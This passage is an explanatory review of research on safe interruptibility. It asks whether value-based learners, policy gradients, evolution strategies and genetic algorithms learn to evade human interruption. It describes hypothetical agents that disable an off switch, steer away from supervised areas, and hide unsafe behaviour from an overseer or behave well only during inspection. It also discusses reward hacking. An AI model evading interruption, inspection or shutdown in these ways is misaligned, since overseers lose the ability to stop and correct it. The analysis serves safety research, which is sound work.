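# Do gradient-free and population-based optimizers learn to evade human intervention?

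## The optimizers and what it means to interrupt them

A robot that learns by trial and error may need an off switch, and under some learning methods it can learn to disable that switch. Pressing the switch stops the robot from earning reward, so behavior that keeps the switch from working earns more, and training strengthens whatever earns more. Orseau and Armstrong described the general problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). An operator sometimes has to press a "big red button" for safety, and the presses themselves change what the agent learns. Do methods that search directly for high-scoring behavior, such as evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and population-based training, produce agents that evade such interventions, and do they do so more than methods such as Q-learning, which estimate how much each action is worth?

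Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small version of the problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A simulated agent crosses a warehouse, drawn as a grid of cells, to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses one point per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route passes through a cell where, half of the time, an interruption freezes the agent until the run ends, and the agent keeps losing points while frozen. A button off this route disables the interruption. An agent that ignores the button scores somewhat less than 50 when it isn't interrupted and −100 when it is, so it averages below −25. An agent that presses the button first takes a longer route but reaches the goal every time. Pressing the button therefore earns a higher average score, even though Leike and colleagues wanted agents to leave it alone.

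In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the points are *rewards*, numbers that reach the agent step by step. One run from start to end is an *episode*, and the total reward in it is the *return*. Many methods give later rewards less weight, so that the return becomes

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is a plain sum. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is often a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All the methods below try to raise the return. They differ in how much of an episode enters the update.

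### Methods that estimate values

Q-learning and Sarsa maintain estimates Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose one step has taken the agent from s to a new state s′ and earned a reward r. Q-learning then moves its estimate part of the way toward a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

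The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Sarsa uses almost the same rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here a′ is the action that actually comes next. Q-learning instead uses the next action with the highest estimate in its target, even when the agent takes a different one. Researchers therefore call Q-learning *off-policy* and Sarsa *on-policy*. Under both rules, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one to explore.

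That one differing term can change what an agent does. In a standard demonstration, the shortest path to a goal runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and it moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the path along the edge because its target leaves out the random moves. Sarsa's target includes them, so it learns a longer path away from the edge. An interruption that forces an action on the agent is similar to a random move, because both can replace the action with the highest estimated value.

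### Methods that adjust the policy itself

Direct policy search changes θ so that the return goes up, and it can do this without estimating the worth of any single action. One branch of it follows gradients. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method. In its episodic form the agent acts for k steps, drawing each action at random from the probabilities that its policy assigns, and receives a single reward R at the end. In present-day notation the update is

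$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The baseline b is typically a running average of past rewards. Each term of the sum points in the direction that makes the action at step t more probable. When an episode's reward exceeds the baseline, the update makes every action in it more probable, including the useless ones, so it takes many episodes to distinguish the actions that mattered. Williams proved that on average these updates point in a direction that increases expected reward. The score is a single total, but the update also requires a record of the agent's choice at each step. Policy gradients are therefore a form of direct policy search, but they are neither gradient-free nor black-box.

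An evolution strategy needs no such record. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that makes n copies of the policy, adds random noise εᵢ (scaled by σ) to the parameters of each copy, runs each copy for an episode and keeps only its total score Fᵢ. It then moves the parameters toward the noise that scored well:

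$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Unlike REINFORCE, which samples random actions, an evolution strategy randomly perturbs the policy itself. Each worker has to report only one number per episode, so Salimans and colleagues could spread the job over 1,440 workers and train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. They replaced raw scores with ranks to limit the effect of outliers.

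Researchers now use the method on much larger networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every parameter of language models with billions of parameters, using 30 noisy copies per round and one reward per complete response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies an evolution strategy to a score that depends on how a model's direct answer fits with its separate answer about its own knowledge, which training on one example at a time handles poorly.

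The weighted sum in an evolution strategy approximates a gradient, which makes "gradient-free" a debatable label for it. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, made this point and then tested a method that has no gradient anywhere, a simple genetic algorithm. Each generation of N networks goes through four steps:

1. Run every network for an episode and take its total reward as its fitness.
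2. Keep the T fittest networks as parents (*truncation selection*).
3. Produce N − 1 children, each a randomly drawn parent plus noise: θ′ = θ + σε.
4. Carry over the best network unchanged.

Because a network can score highest by luck, Such and colleagues ran the top ten candidates for 30 more episodes each before choosing the best. With a population of 1,000, they evolved networks of over four million parameters that played Atari games roughly as well as networks trained by deep Q-learning, a policy gradient method and an evolution strategy. In this algorithm, a network's score matters mainly because it determines whether the network makes the top T. A network that barely makes it is as likely to become a parent as the second best, while one that barely misses leaves no descendants. The algorithm also credits the policy as a whole, including how it would have acted in situations that never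 came up.

Population-based training usually applies this kind of selection to models that are also learning by gradient updates. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 game-playing agents in parallel, each with its own gradient updates. The procedure evaluated each agent every one to ten million steps, using the returns from its last ten episodes. Under one of their two selection rules, an agent in the bottom 20% received the parameters and training settings of a random agent from the top 20%. The procedure then altered the copied settings, such as the learning rate, for instance by multiplying each by 1.2 or 0.8, and gradient training resumed. In a toy problem with two learners, most of the benefit came from the copying and little from the altered settings.

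The copying matters for evasion because it transfers a network's parameters as well as its settings. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an inner loop that learns and an outer loop that selects. Because the outer loop also acts on parameters, it can favor behavior that the inner learner alone has no incentive to acquire.

The common labels cut across one another, as the table shows.

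| Method | Kind | What reaches the update | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Value-based | Each step: state, action, reward, next state | Only if a network holds the estimates |
| Sarsa | Value-based | The same, plus the next action | Only if a network holds the estimates |
| REINFORCE | Direct policy search | Total reward and the agent's own choices at each step | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Direct policy search, black-box | One total score per noisy copy | Approximated from scores |
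| Genetic algorithm | Direct policy search, black-box | One total score per candidate | No |
| Population-based training | Selection around another learner | Recent returns in the outer loop; the inner learner's usual data inside | Usually in the inner loop only |

The papers that brought the last three methods to deep networks measured performance on games, simulated robots and other benchmarks. They are evidence about how selection works, but only indirect evidence about what it does when a person intervenes.

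### How an intervention gets into training

A person can interrupt an agent by overriding its actions. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with another, such as a routine that backs a robot away from a cliff. The agent's own policy then resumes, but the agent's history now includes actions that policy did not choose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the idea to any setting where the executed action can differ from the chosen one, such as when a supervisor intervenes or a motor is damaged.

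Freezing the agent, as in the warehouse grid, stops it from acting while the episode continues. How much this lowers the return depends on the reward for each idle step, which is −1 in the grid.

Ending the episode cuts off all further reward. This is a loss when steps earn points, but it can be a gain when they lose points, and a learner may then come to seek the interruption. Engineers often cut episodes short for reasons unrelated to safety. Salimans and colleagues capped episode length so that fast workers would not sit idle while slow ones finished, and suggested a limit of twice the average length. Such and colleagues stopped every Atari episode at 20,000 frames.

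Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs is also likely to introduce a bias, even though the scores from those runs never reach the learner. Suppose an operator stops a robot only when it is about to fall, and then discards those runs. The remaining runs contain no falls, so a reckless policy looks as good as a careful one.

A person can also intervene in a population-based optimizer by removing a candidate from the population. If an inspector rejects a policy for dangerous behavior, the policy leaves no descendants, just as if it had scored low in a genetic algorithm. The intervention is therefore a form of selection. The trait the inspector noticed becomes rarer, and so does anything that made it easy to notice. Q-learning has no built-in equivalent, but people who train several Q-learning agents and keep the one they like are selecting by hand.

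### What counts as learning to evade

A method *learns to evade* intervention when its learned policy lowers the chance or the effect of an intervention, compared with the policy the same method would have produced had nobody intervened. Pressing the button in the warehouse grid lowers the chance, while hurrying through the valuable part of a task before the supervisor usually arrives would lower the effect. The definition covers both steering toward situations with less oversight and shaping the policy so that it does not set off an intervention, which Langlois and Everitt distinguish. The contrasting ideal is *safe interruptibility*, where the learner ends up acting as if no interruption would ever come again.

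None of this requires an agent to want anything. Krueger and colleagues likewise say that an incentive for a behavior exists to the extent that the behavior would raise performance. A learner may still fail to learn the behavior because it has too little capacity or training, or by chance. Negative results are therefore hard to interpret, since an experiment in which no agent evades intervention may only have used agents too weak to learn how.

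The definition also covers behavior that looks innocent. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half of the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which gives it a reward of 0. Going out for a box therefore yields 0.5 on average, so the robot gets more reward by staying indoors. This change in policy makes interruptions rarer, even though the robot hasn't disabled a switch or fooled anyone, and it leaves the more important job undone.

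The reward in that story is correct, as Orseau and Armstrong assume from the start. Reward hacking instead begins with a faulty reward, which lets the agent score well on the training measure without doing what the designer wanted. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), crediting Skalse and colleagues, defines it as over-optimizing on vulnerabilities in a poorly defined reward function. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, though nobody was interrupting it. A rough way to distinguish reward hacking from evading interruption is to train the agent again without interventions. This removes the reason to press the warehouse button, but the Tetris agent would still have a reason to pause the game.

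Researchers disagree about whether a bad reward fully explains reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to gradient updates that drift from the model's earlier learning path into directions that raise the score without improving real performance. That explanation would not apply directly to a genetic algorithm, which makes no gradient updates.

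Evasion and reward hacking also overlap. Leike and colleagues list the off switch and the exploitation of reward errors as separate problems but classify both as *specification* problems, because in both the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designers want. By that standard, pressing the button is another way to score well while doing something unwanted. The two also coincide when the intervention is a test. If people remove every candidate that fails an inspection, a policy that behaves well only during inspection both exploits a faulty measure and escapes removal.

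## Why some value-based learners ignore interruptions

In the rain example, shutdowns lower the average reward for carrying boxes in from outside below the 0.6 for sorting them indoors. If a person shuts the robot down on a fraction p of its trips outside, the average reward for an outdoor job is 1 − p, so sorting becomes the better job once p exceeds 0.4. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the robot's experience, which mixes the task with the person's habit of stepping in, so the robot learns about both as if they were one thing.

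Orseau and Armstrong's remedy begins with interruptions that override the robot's actions instead of changing what happens to it. Suppose a robot outdoors can either carry a box in, for a reward of 1, or walk in empty-handed, for a reward of 0. When it rains, the operator's signal makes it walk in empty-handed. The robot then records a reward of 0 for walking in empty-handed, which is correct in any weather, and a reward of 1 every time it carries a box in. A learner with a separate estimate for each action could go on valuing the outdoor job at its full value. Whether it does depends on its update rule. On this question, Orseau and Armstrong proved theorems about interruption itself, though in idealized settings.

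### What safe interruptibility requires

An interruption scheme in their framework has three parts. The *initiation function* I looks at the history h of actions and observations so far and gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start, for instance because a sensor finds the robot at the edge of a cliff or because an operator has sent a signal. The *interruption policy* supplies the actions during the interruption, such as stepping back or stopping. The third part is a probability bound θ, which limits how often the interruption takes effect. Together they turn the agent's own policy π, the *base policy*, into an interruptible one:

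$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

The bound θ is the probability that a button press works, not how often a person presses the button, so it is part of the agent's design. An agent that is always interrupted in some situation never learns what its own actions would do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1, so that some presses fail, and require it to approach 1 over time.

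To define safe interruptibility, they let the agent run with interruptions up to time t and then compare two futures that contain no interruptions. In one future the best possible policy takes over. In the other the agent continues with its base policy. If V* and V^π are the expected returns in these two futures, the base policy is safely interruptible when

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\right) = 0$$

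with probability 1. This must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, given some suitable sequence of θ that tends to 1. In a weaker version only the average of the gap over time has to vanish.

A safely interruptible agent has no reason to prevent or provoke interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, describes safe interruptibility in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader property of an agent that helps its operators correct or replace it.

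### A policy that earns the most and still fails

Safe interruptibility conflicts with the usual aim of reinforcement learning, which is to get as much reward as possible in the circumstances. Orseau and Armstrong show the conflict with a two-state environment and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a gives 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions occur only in state 2, where they force the agent to take b.

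Without interruptions the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Now let interruptions take effect at least half of the time. The value of always choosing a then falls below

$$1 + 0.5\times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

The first term is the reward for moving to state 2, and the second is the discounted reward there, which the interruptions cut in half. The last term overestimates the later rewards because it includes a reward of 1 for every later step, although interruptions will lower some of those rewards too.

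An agent that maximizes value in this situation stays in state 1, which is worth 1.8. It never enters state 2 again, so it is never interrupted again. But the best uninterrupted policy is worth 2, and because the gap of 0.2 remains at every step, the agent's policy fails even the weaker version of the definition. The policy of always choosing action *a* passes, although it earns less while the interruptions last.

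This evasion looks innocent, since the agent only prefers one state to another. The example also shows that the definition doesn't measure competence, because a learner that correctly works out how to earn the most under interruption fails it. To pass, a learner has to wrongly expect that it won't be interrupted in the future.

### Where the interruption enters the update

Q-learning makes exactly this mistake. Suppose that the agent takes a in state 1 and arrives in state 2, where the operator's signal forces it to take b. When Q-learning updates its estimate for a in state 1, the target is

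$$1 + 0.5\,\max\{Q(2,a),\,Q(2,b)\}$$

The maximum is the larger of the two estimates regardless of which action comes next, so forcing b does not affect this target. The agent then takes b and receives a reward of 0, and Q-learning updates its estimate for b in state 2. That estimate should be low, because b gives a reward of 0 whether or not it is forced. The estimate for a in state 2 does not change.

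With enough experience, the estimates settle at 2 for action a in either state, 1.9 for b in state 1 and 1 for b in state 2. The agent would have learned the same values without interruptions. Interruptions change how often Q-learning samples each action but not the values it learns, so the agent continues to walk into state 2.

Sarsa's target for the same step is 1 + 0.5 Q(2, b), because b is the action that actually comes next. Once random exploration has died away, Sarsa's target is on average

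$$r + \gamma\left[\theta I(s')\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}}Q(s',a') + \big(1-\theta I(s')\big)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The interruption affects the estimate through the first term inside the brackets. In the two-state example, taking b in state 2 gives a reward of 0, and whatever follows is worth at most 2, so with a discount factor of 0.5, b is worth at most 1. As θ approaches 1, the value of a in state 1 therefore can't exceed 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Staying in state 1 is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay. Orseau and Armstrong use this environment to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weaker sense.

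In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) reason that the cliff demonstration would have the same result if the cliff were replaced by a zone where an operator interrupts the agent. Sarsa would learn to avoid the zone, and Q-learning would not. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains more generally that a learner like Q-learning behaves as if it will always act optimally from now on, and so in effect ignores the possibility that someone will change its policy.

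Sarsa needs only a small change. In Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, the target uses the estimate for an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the next state, even if an interruption makes the agent do something else. In state 2, the agent would still take the forced b, but if its own policy would have chosen a, the target would contain the estimate for a. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe Sarsa ends up with the same values as Q-learning, and so meets the stronger version of the definition.

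Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe the repair as compensation. If a is the action the agent's own policy would have taken next and a′ is the forced one, they add a correction to Sarsa's updated estimate:

$$C = \alpha\gamma\left[Q(s',a) - Q(s',a')\right]$$

With the settled values above, C is α × 0.5 × (2 − 1), or half the learning rate. This equals the amount that the forced action removed from the update. For Q-learning, the same calculation gives zero because its target does not depend on the policy the agent follows.

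This repair is possible because Sarsa's update rule contains an explicit term for the next action, which a programmer can change. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible as easily. For these methods, they cite the paper that introduced REINFORCE.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem for Q-learning covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and rewards are bounded. The learning rates for each action must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The theorem also assumes that Q-learning stores its values in a table, with one entry for each action in each state, rather than in a neural network.

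The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Where interruptions apply, this requires two unlikely events at once, a failed interruption and a random exploratory action. Let n be the number of visits to a state so far. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the probability of exploring is c/√n and the probability that an interruption fails is c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no larger than 1. The chance of both is proportional to 1/n. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ grows without limit, the agent keeps making such attempts forever. If both probabilities shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the attempts would no longer be guaranteed to continue.

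Another of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules depends only on time, with θ = 1 − c′/log t. If c′ is 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps, and it becomes 99% reliable only after about 10⁴³ steps. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start but slows learning in the states where interruptions happen. Either way, an operator who needs a dependable emergency stop during training could not rely on the full proof. Orseau and Armstrong list faster schedules as an open question.

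Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to arbitrary changes of action, and point out that the program must record the action the agent executed. Suppose it records the chosen action instead. In state 2 the agent chooses a, the interruption replaces it with b, and the program records the resulting 0 as the reward for a. If this happens half of the time, a seems to give an average reward of 0.5, so the interruption affects the estimates again. Langlois and Everitt also warn that the usual method of occasionally acting at random no longer guarantees exploration, because whatever changes the agent's actions can also change its random ones.

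Q-learning's indifference to interruption also depends on the form the interruption takes. Leike and colleagues note that the proposed solution relies on overriding the agent's action, whereas the interruption in their warehouse grid forces the agent to stay in one cell. If the freeze is part of the environment, every action in that cell has the same result, a reward of −1 and no movement. Taking the maximum over next actions then can't avoid the loss, which spreads back to the estimates for earlier steps. Ending the episode has a similar effect, because there is no next action and the target includes only the last reward. In both cases a Q-learning agent has the same reason as any other learner to press the button that disables the interruption. Switching a machine off may not be one of the interventions to which Q-learning is indifferent.

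Even where all of this holds, the theorem describes only the limit of endless training. Möhn, who posted a notebook of experiments with Sarsa and Q-learning, objects that interruptions can still influence an agent before it reaches that limit. The agents balanced a pole on a simulated cart, and an interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. With interruptions, both algorithms kept the cart further left on average. The mean position for Q-learning was −0.16 with interruptions and −0.07 without, and for Sarsa it was −0.12 and −0.06. Möhn drew no firm conclusion from these numbers, and the experiments don't test the theorem because the interruptions ended episodes instead of overriding actions. The objection doesn't depend on these results, because any real robot has had only finite training, and the theorem sets no bound on how far its behavior may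 still be from the limit.

Åslund and colleagues point out that earlier work also assumed, without saying so, that an operator can interrupt the agent in any state and that the agent always perceives its state correctly. In their example, an attacker makes a dangerous state look like a familiar one. An agent that has stopped exploring takes the action that suits the familiar state and gets stuck where nobody can interrupt it. They propose keeping some randomness in the policy forever, so the agent no longer follows the optimal policy all the time.

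Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, argues that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it can't help with an agent that foresees interruptions before experiencing any. Orseau and Armstrong do have a result about planning. They consider an idealized agent, which no computer could run, that follows the best plan for the first model of the world that fits its history and explores in random bursts. They prove that a modified version of this agent is safely interruptible, in the weaker sense, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. So the ability to plan doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. But the proof doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about an agent that knows it has an off switch and needs to stay on to reach its goals, because the interruption mechanism in the proof belongs to the agent and not to the environment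 that its models describe.

### Several learners in one environment

The guarantee for a single learner can also fail when several learners share an environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for speed and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because the penalty is small and Adam then doesn't brake. Adam can still take control of his car at any moment, but he will be afraid to brake even if there is snow on the road.

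In an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, Bob never interrupts his own car. The car learns from interruptions to another learning car, which it treats as ordinary traffic behavior. They therefore argue that giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not solve the problem.

Systems with several learners also need a new definition, because the original one compares the agent with an optimal policy. When there are several learners, what is optimal for one depends on what the others do, and learning may never converge. *Dynamic safe interruptibility* instead applies to each step of learning. It requires that the agents keep exploring everything despite interruptions. It also requires that an agent learn the same thing from the same situation and action whether or not interruptions are in force. Formally, given the current estimates, the state and the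 action, the probabilities for the next estimates must not depend on θ.

Whether Q-learning meets this standard depends on what each agent can observe. It does, given enough exploration, if every agent sees the actions of all the others and keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions. An interruption then changes only which combination occurs, and so which estimate is updated. This is the same argument as for a single agent. However, the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of agents, so in practice people often use *independent learners*, which keep estimates for their own actions only.

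El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners fail, using a game with a single state. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. Suppose that B currently prefers 1 and explores with probability ε. When A chooses 0, it gets a reward only if B also chooses 0, which requires that B isn't interrupted and that its random exploration lands on 0. The probability is

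$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$$

With ε = 0.1, this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ is 0.9. A's estimate for choosing 0 therefore depends on how often somebody interrupts B. The maximum in Q-learning's target does not remove this dependence, because the interruption changes the reward that A receives for its own action.

A signal at the end of each step can restore the standard by telling every agent whether anyone was interrupted during that step, so that each agent can leave interrupted steps out of its learning. Deleting interrupted episodes, by contrast, biases the estimates, as a worked example in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows. Leaving out interrupted steps avoids this bias in El Mhamdi and colleagues' model because interruptions there depend on the situation before the agents act, not on how the step turns out. The remaining steps therefore still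 accurately show what follows from each action when nobody intervenes. The bias would return if operators stepped in because of an outcome and the program deleted the steps that led to it.

The new definition is also weaker than the original in one respect, because interruptions can still cause the agents to visit some situations more often than others. Where learning could settle into several stable patterns, this may affect which one it reaches. The proofs again apply only to agents that store their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect a further problem with neural networks, which may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest that choosing more of the training data from long uninterrupted stretches would probably help.

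## Why direct policy search takes interruptions into account

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether direct policy search has a fix like Safe Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt later worked out which equation each learning method would satisfy if training went on forever, and whether interruptions appear in that equation. Their propositions are about interruption itself.

### Chosen and executed actions

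Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a discount factor γ, a reward function R(s, a) and the probabilities P_S(s′ | s, a) of moving from one state to another. A *modified-action Markov decision process* (MAMDP) adds one component, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that the agent ends up taking action a in state s when its policy is π. The agent then has two policies. Training adjusts the *virtual policy* π, while the *empirical policy*

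$$\dot\pi(a\mid s) = P_A(a\mid \pi, s)$$

describes what the agent actually does. Without interventions the two are the same. Under Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, the empirical policy is a mixture of π and the interruption policy. Under a filter that forbids some actions, it gives those actions a probability of zero and scales up the others.

P_A can depend on the whole policy as well as the action the agent has just chosen. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who tries to interpret the hidden activations of a policy network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. The agent cannot inspect the supervisor in the same way. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model to show that each decision can depend on the state but not on the result of the modification.

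An agent can reduce the reward it loses to modifications in two ways. It can steer toward states where modifications constrain it less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. A learning method that prefers such policies has an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent can also avoid a modification at the current step, by choosing actions that don't trigger it or by having a policy that falsely looks harmless to an overseer. Langlois and Everitt call a preference for policies of this second kind an *adversarial policy incentive*.

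A diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it affects shows which incentives an objective allows. A method has a reason to respond to P_A only if two routes lead from P_A to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. The diagram allows the policy incentive if the routes meet at an action, before the route through the policy has reached any state, and the state incentive if they meet at a state or later. Whether evasion is worthwhile in a particular environment still depends on the rewards there.

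### Four objectives

In a simple example, a delivery robot can take either a supervised hall or an unsupervised back corridor. Running through the hall earns 10, walking through it earns 6, and taking the corridor earns 5. When the robot tries to run in the hall, a supervisor almost always stops it, and it earns 0. The supervisor misses a rare attempt, so the robot has some experience of what running earns.

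The first objective is plain *reward maximization*:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{RM}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Every black-box search over policies pursues this objective, whether it uses an evolution strategy or a genetic algorithm. Langlois and Everitt prove (Proposition 1) that a policy satisfies this objective exactly when it is optimal for the environment with the modifications in place. The proof takes one line, because the objective and the definition of an optimal policy both require the highest expected return. The objective includes every path from P_A to the reward, so it allows both adversarial incentives.

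In the example, the best policy is to take the hall and walk, which is what the supervisor wants. But if the supervisor recognized running only by its sound, a quiet run would earn 10, and the same objective would favor that. Return does not measure whether a policy complies with the supervisor or evades them. Much of the behavior that the "adversarial" policy incentive favors is therefore ordinary obedience.

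Q-learning instead aims at *Bellman optimality*:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\max_{a'}Q(s',a'), \qquad \pi(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

P_A does not appear in these equations, which are the same ones that define the best policy in an environment without modifications. By Proposition 2, their solution is that policy, so this objective allows neither incentive. The robot learns that running in the hall earns 10, so it goes to the hall and tries to run. It keeps trying even though the supervisor stops it nearly every time.

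Langlois and Everitt note that policies that ignore action modifications will also fail to detect and avoid damage to themselves. If driving through water makes a robot's motors misfire, and the designer models the misfires as action modifications, Q-learning gives the robot no reason to avoid water. The designer can fix this by recording the action the robot chose, which makes the misfires part of the environment. This works only if the modification depends on the robot's choice in its current state and not on the rest of its policy.

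Sarsa evaluates the policy it is following, and here the standard equation becomes ambiguous. The next action in the target could come from the virtual policy or from the empirical one. The *virtual policy value* objective uses the virtual policy:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q(s',a')$$

The *empirical policy value* objective uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

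$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P_A(\pi,s')}\,Q(s',a')$$

Under both objectives, the policy must also choose the action with the highest Q in every state.

Virtual Sarsa, which works like Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, has the virtual objective. P_A does not appear in the equation here either, and a policy that always takes the best action according to its own values is optimal in an ordinary MDP. By Proposition 3, Virtual Sarsa's objective has the same solutions as Q-learning's, so the robot again goes to the hall and tries to run.

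Ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, has the empirical objective. For any fixed policy, its values equal the ordinary values of the empirical policy (Proposition 4), so they correctly account for later interventions. But it chooses the current action as if that action will go through. In the hall, running has a value of 10 and walking a value of 6, so the robot tries to run. At the entrance, the hall is worth almost nothing because the supervisor will stop the robot there, so the robot takes the corridor. Empirical Sarsa therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. In this example it avoids supervision, while black-box search, which has both incentives, would walk through the hall in full view of the supervisor.

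The empirical objective may also have no solution. In a counterexample from Langlois and Everitt, with a discount factor of 0.9, action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2 and action 2 ends it with a reward of −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. A modification replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. For a policy that mixes actions 1 and 3, the value of action 3 is at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the policy should always choose it. Once it does, the modification applies, the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the policy should switch to action 1.

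A direct search for return would behave differently in this environment. If α is the probability of choosing action 3, the expected return is

$$\frac{2-\alpha}{1-0.9\,\alpha}$$

for any α below 1. It is about 9.3 at α = 0.99 and approaches 10, but at α = 1 it drops to −2. There is no exact optimum, and the search has a reason to move as close to the trigger as it can without setting it off.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

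Leike and colleagues suggested that Sarsa responds to interruptions because it is on-policy, and that Q-learning doesn't because it is off-policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not predict whether an algorithm responds to interruptions.

| Algorithm | On- or off-policy | What stands for the future in the update | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off | The highest-valued next action | No | No |
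| Virtual Sarsa | On | A next action drawn from the policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | On | The next action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | On | The whole return | Yes | Yes |

The three on-policy methods have three different sets of incentives, one of which matches that of off-policy Q-learning. According to Langlois and Everitt, an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit. They add that learning algorithms are often more efficient because they assume something about the structure of the world, and that a designer can use such an assumption to keep an agent from taking interruptions into account. Black-box search assumes very little, which is one reason it needs so much data and also leaves designers few assumptions to use in this way.

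### Where policy gradients fit

Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method, in one additional experiment. They reported that it behaves differently from all the other algorithms and left a precise account to future work. Much of that account follows from the definitions above. The derivation below is not a published theorem.

Suppose that at each step the policy proposes an action x_t, and an overseer's rule M(a_t | s_t, x_t) determines the action a_t that the agent takes. With ρ for the probability of the starting state, the probability of a whole episode is

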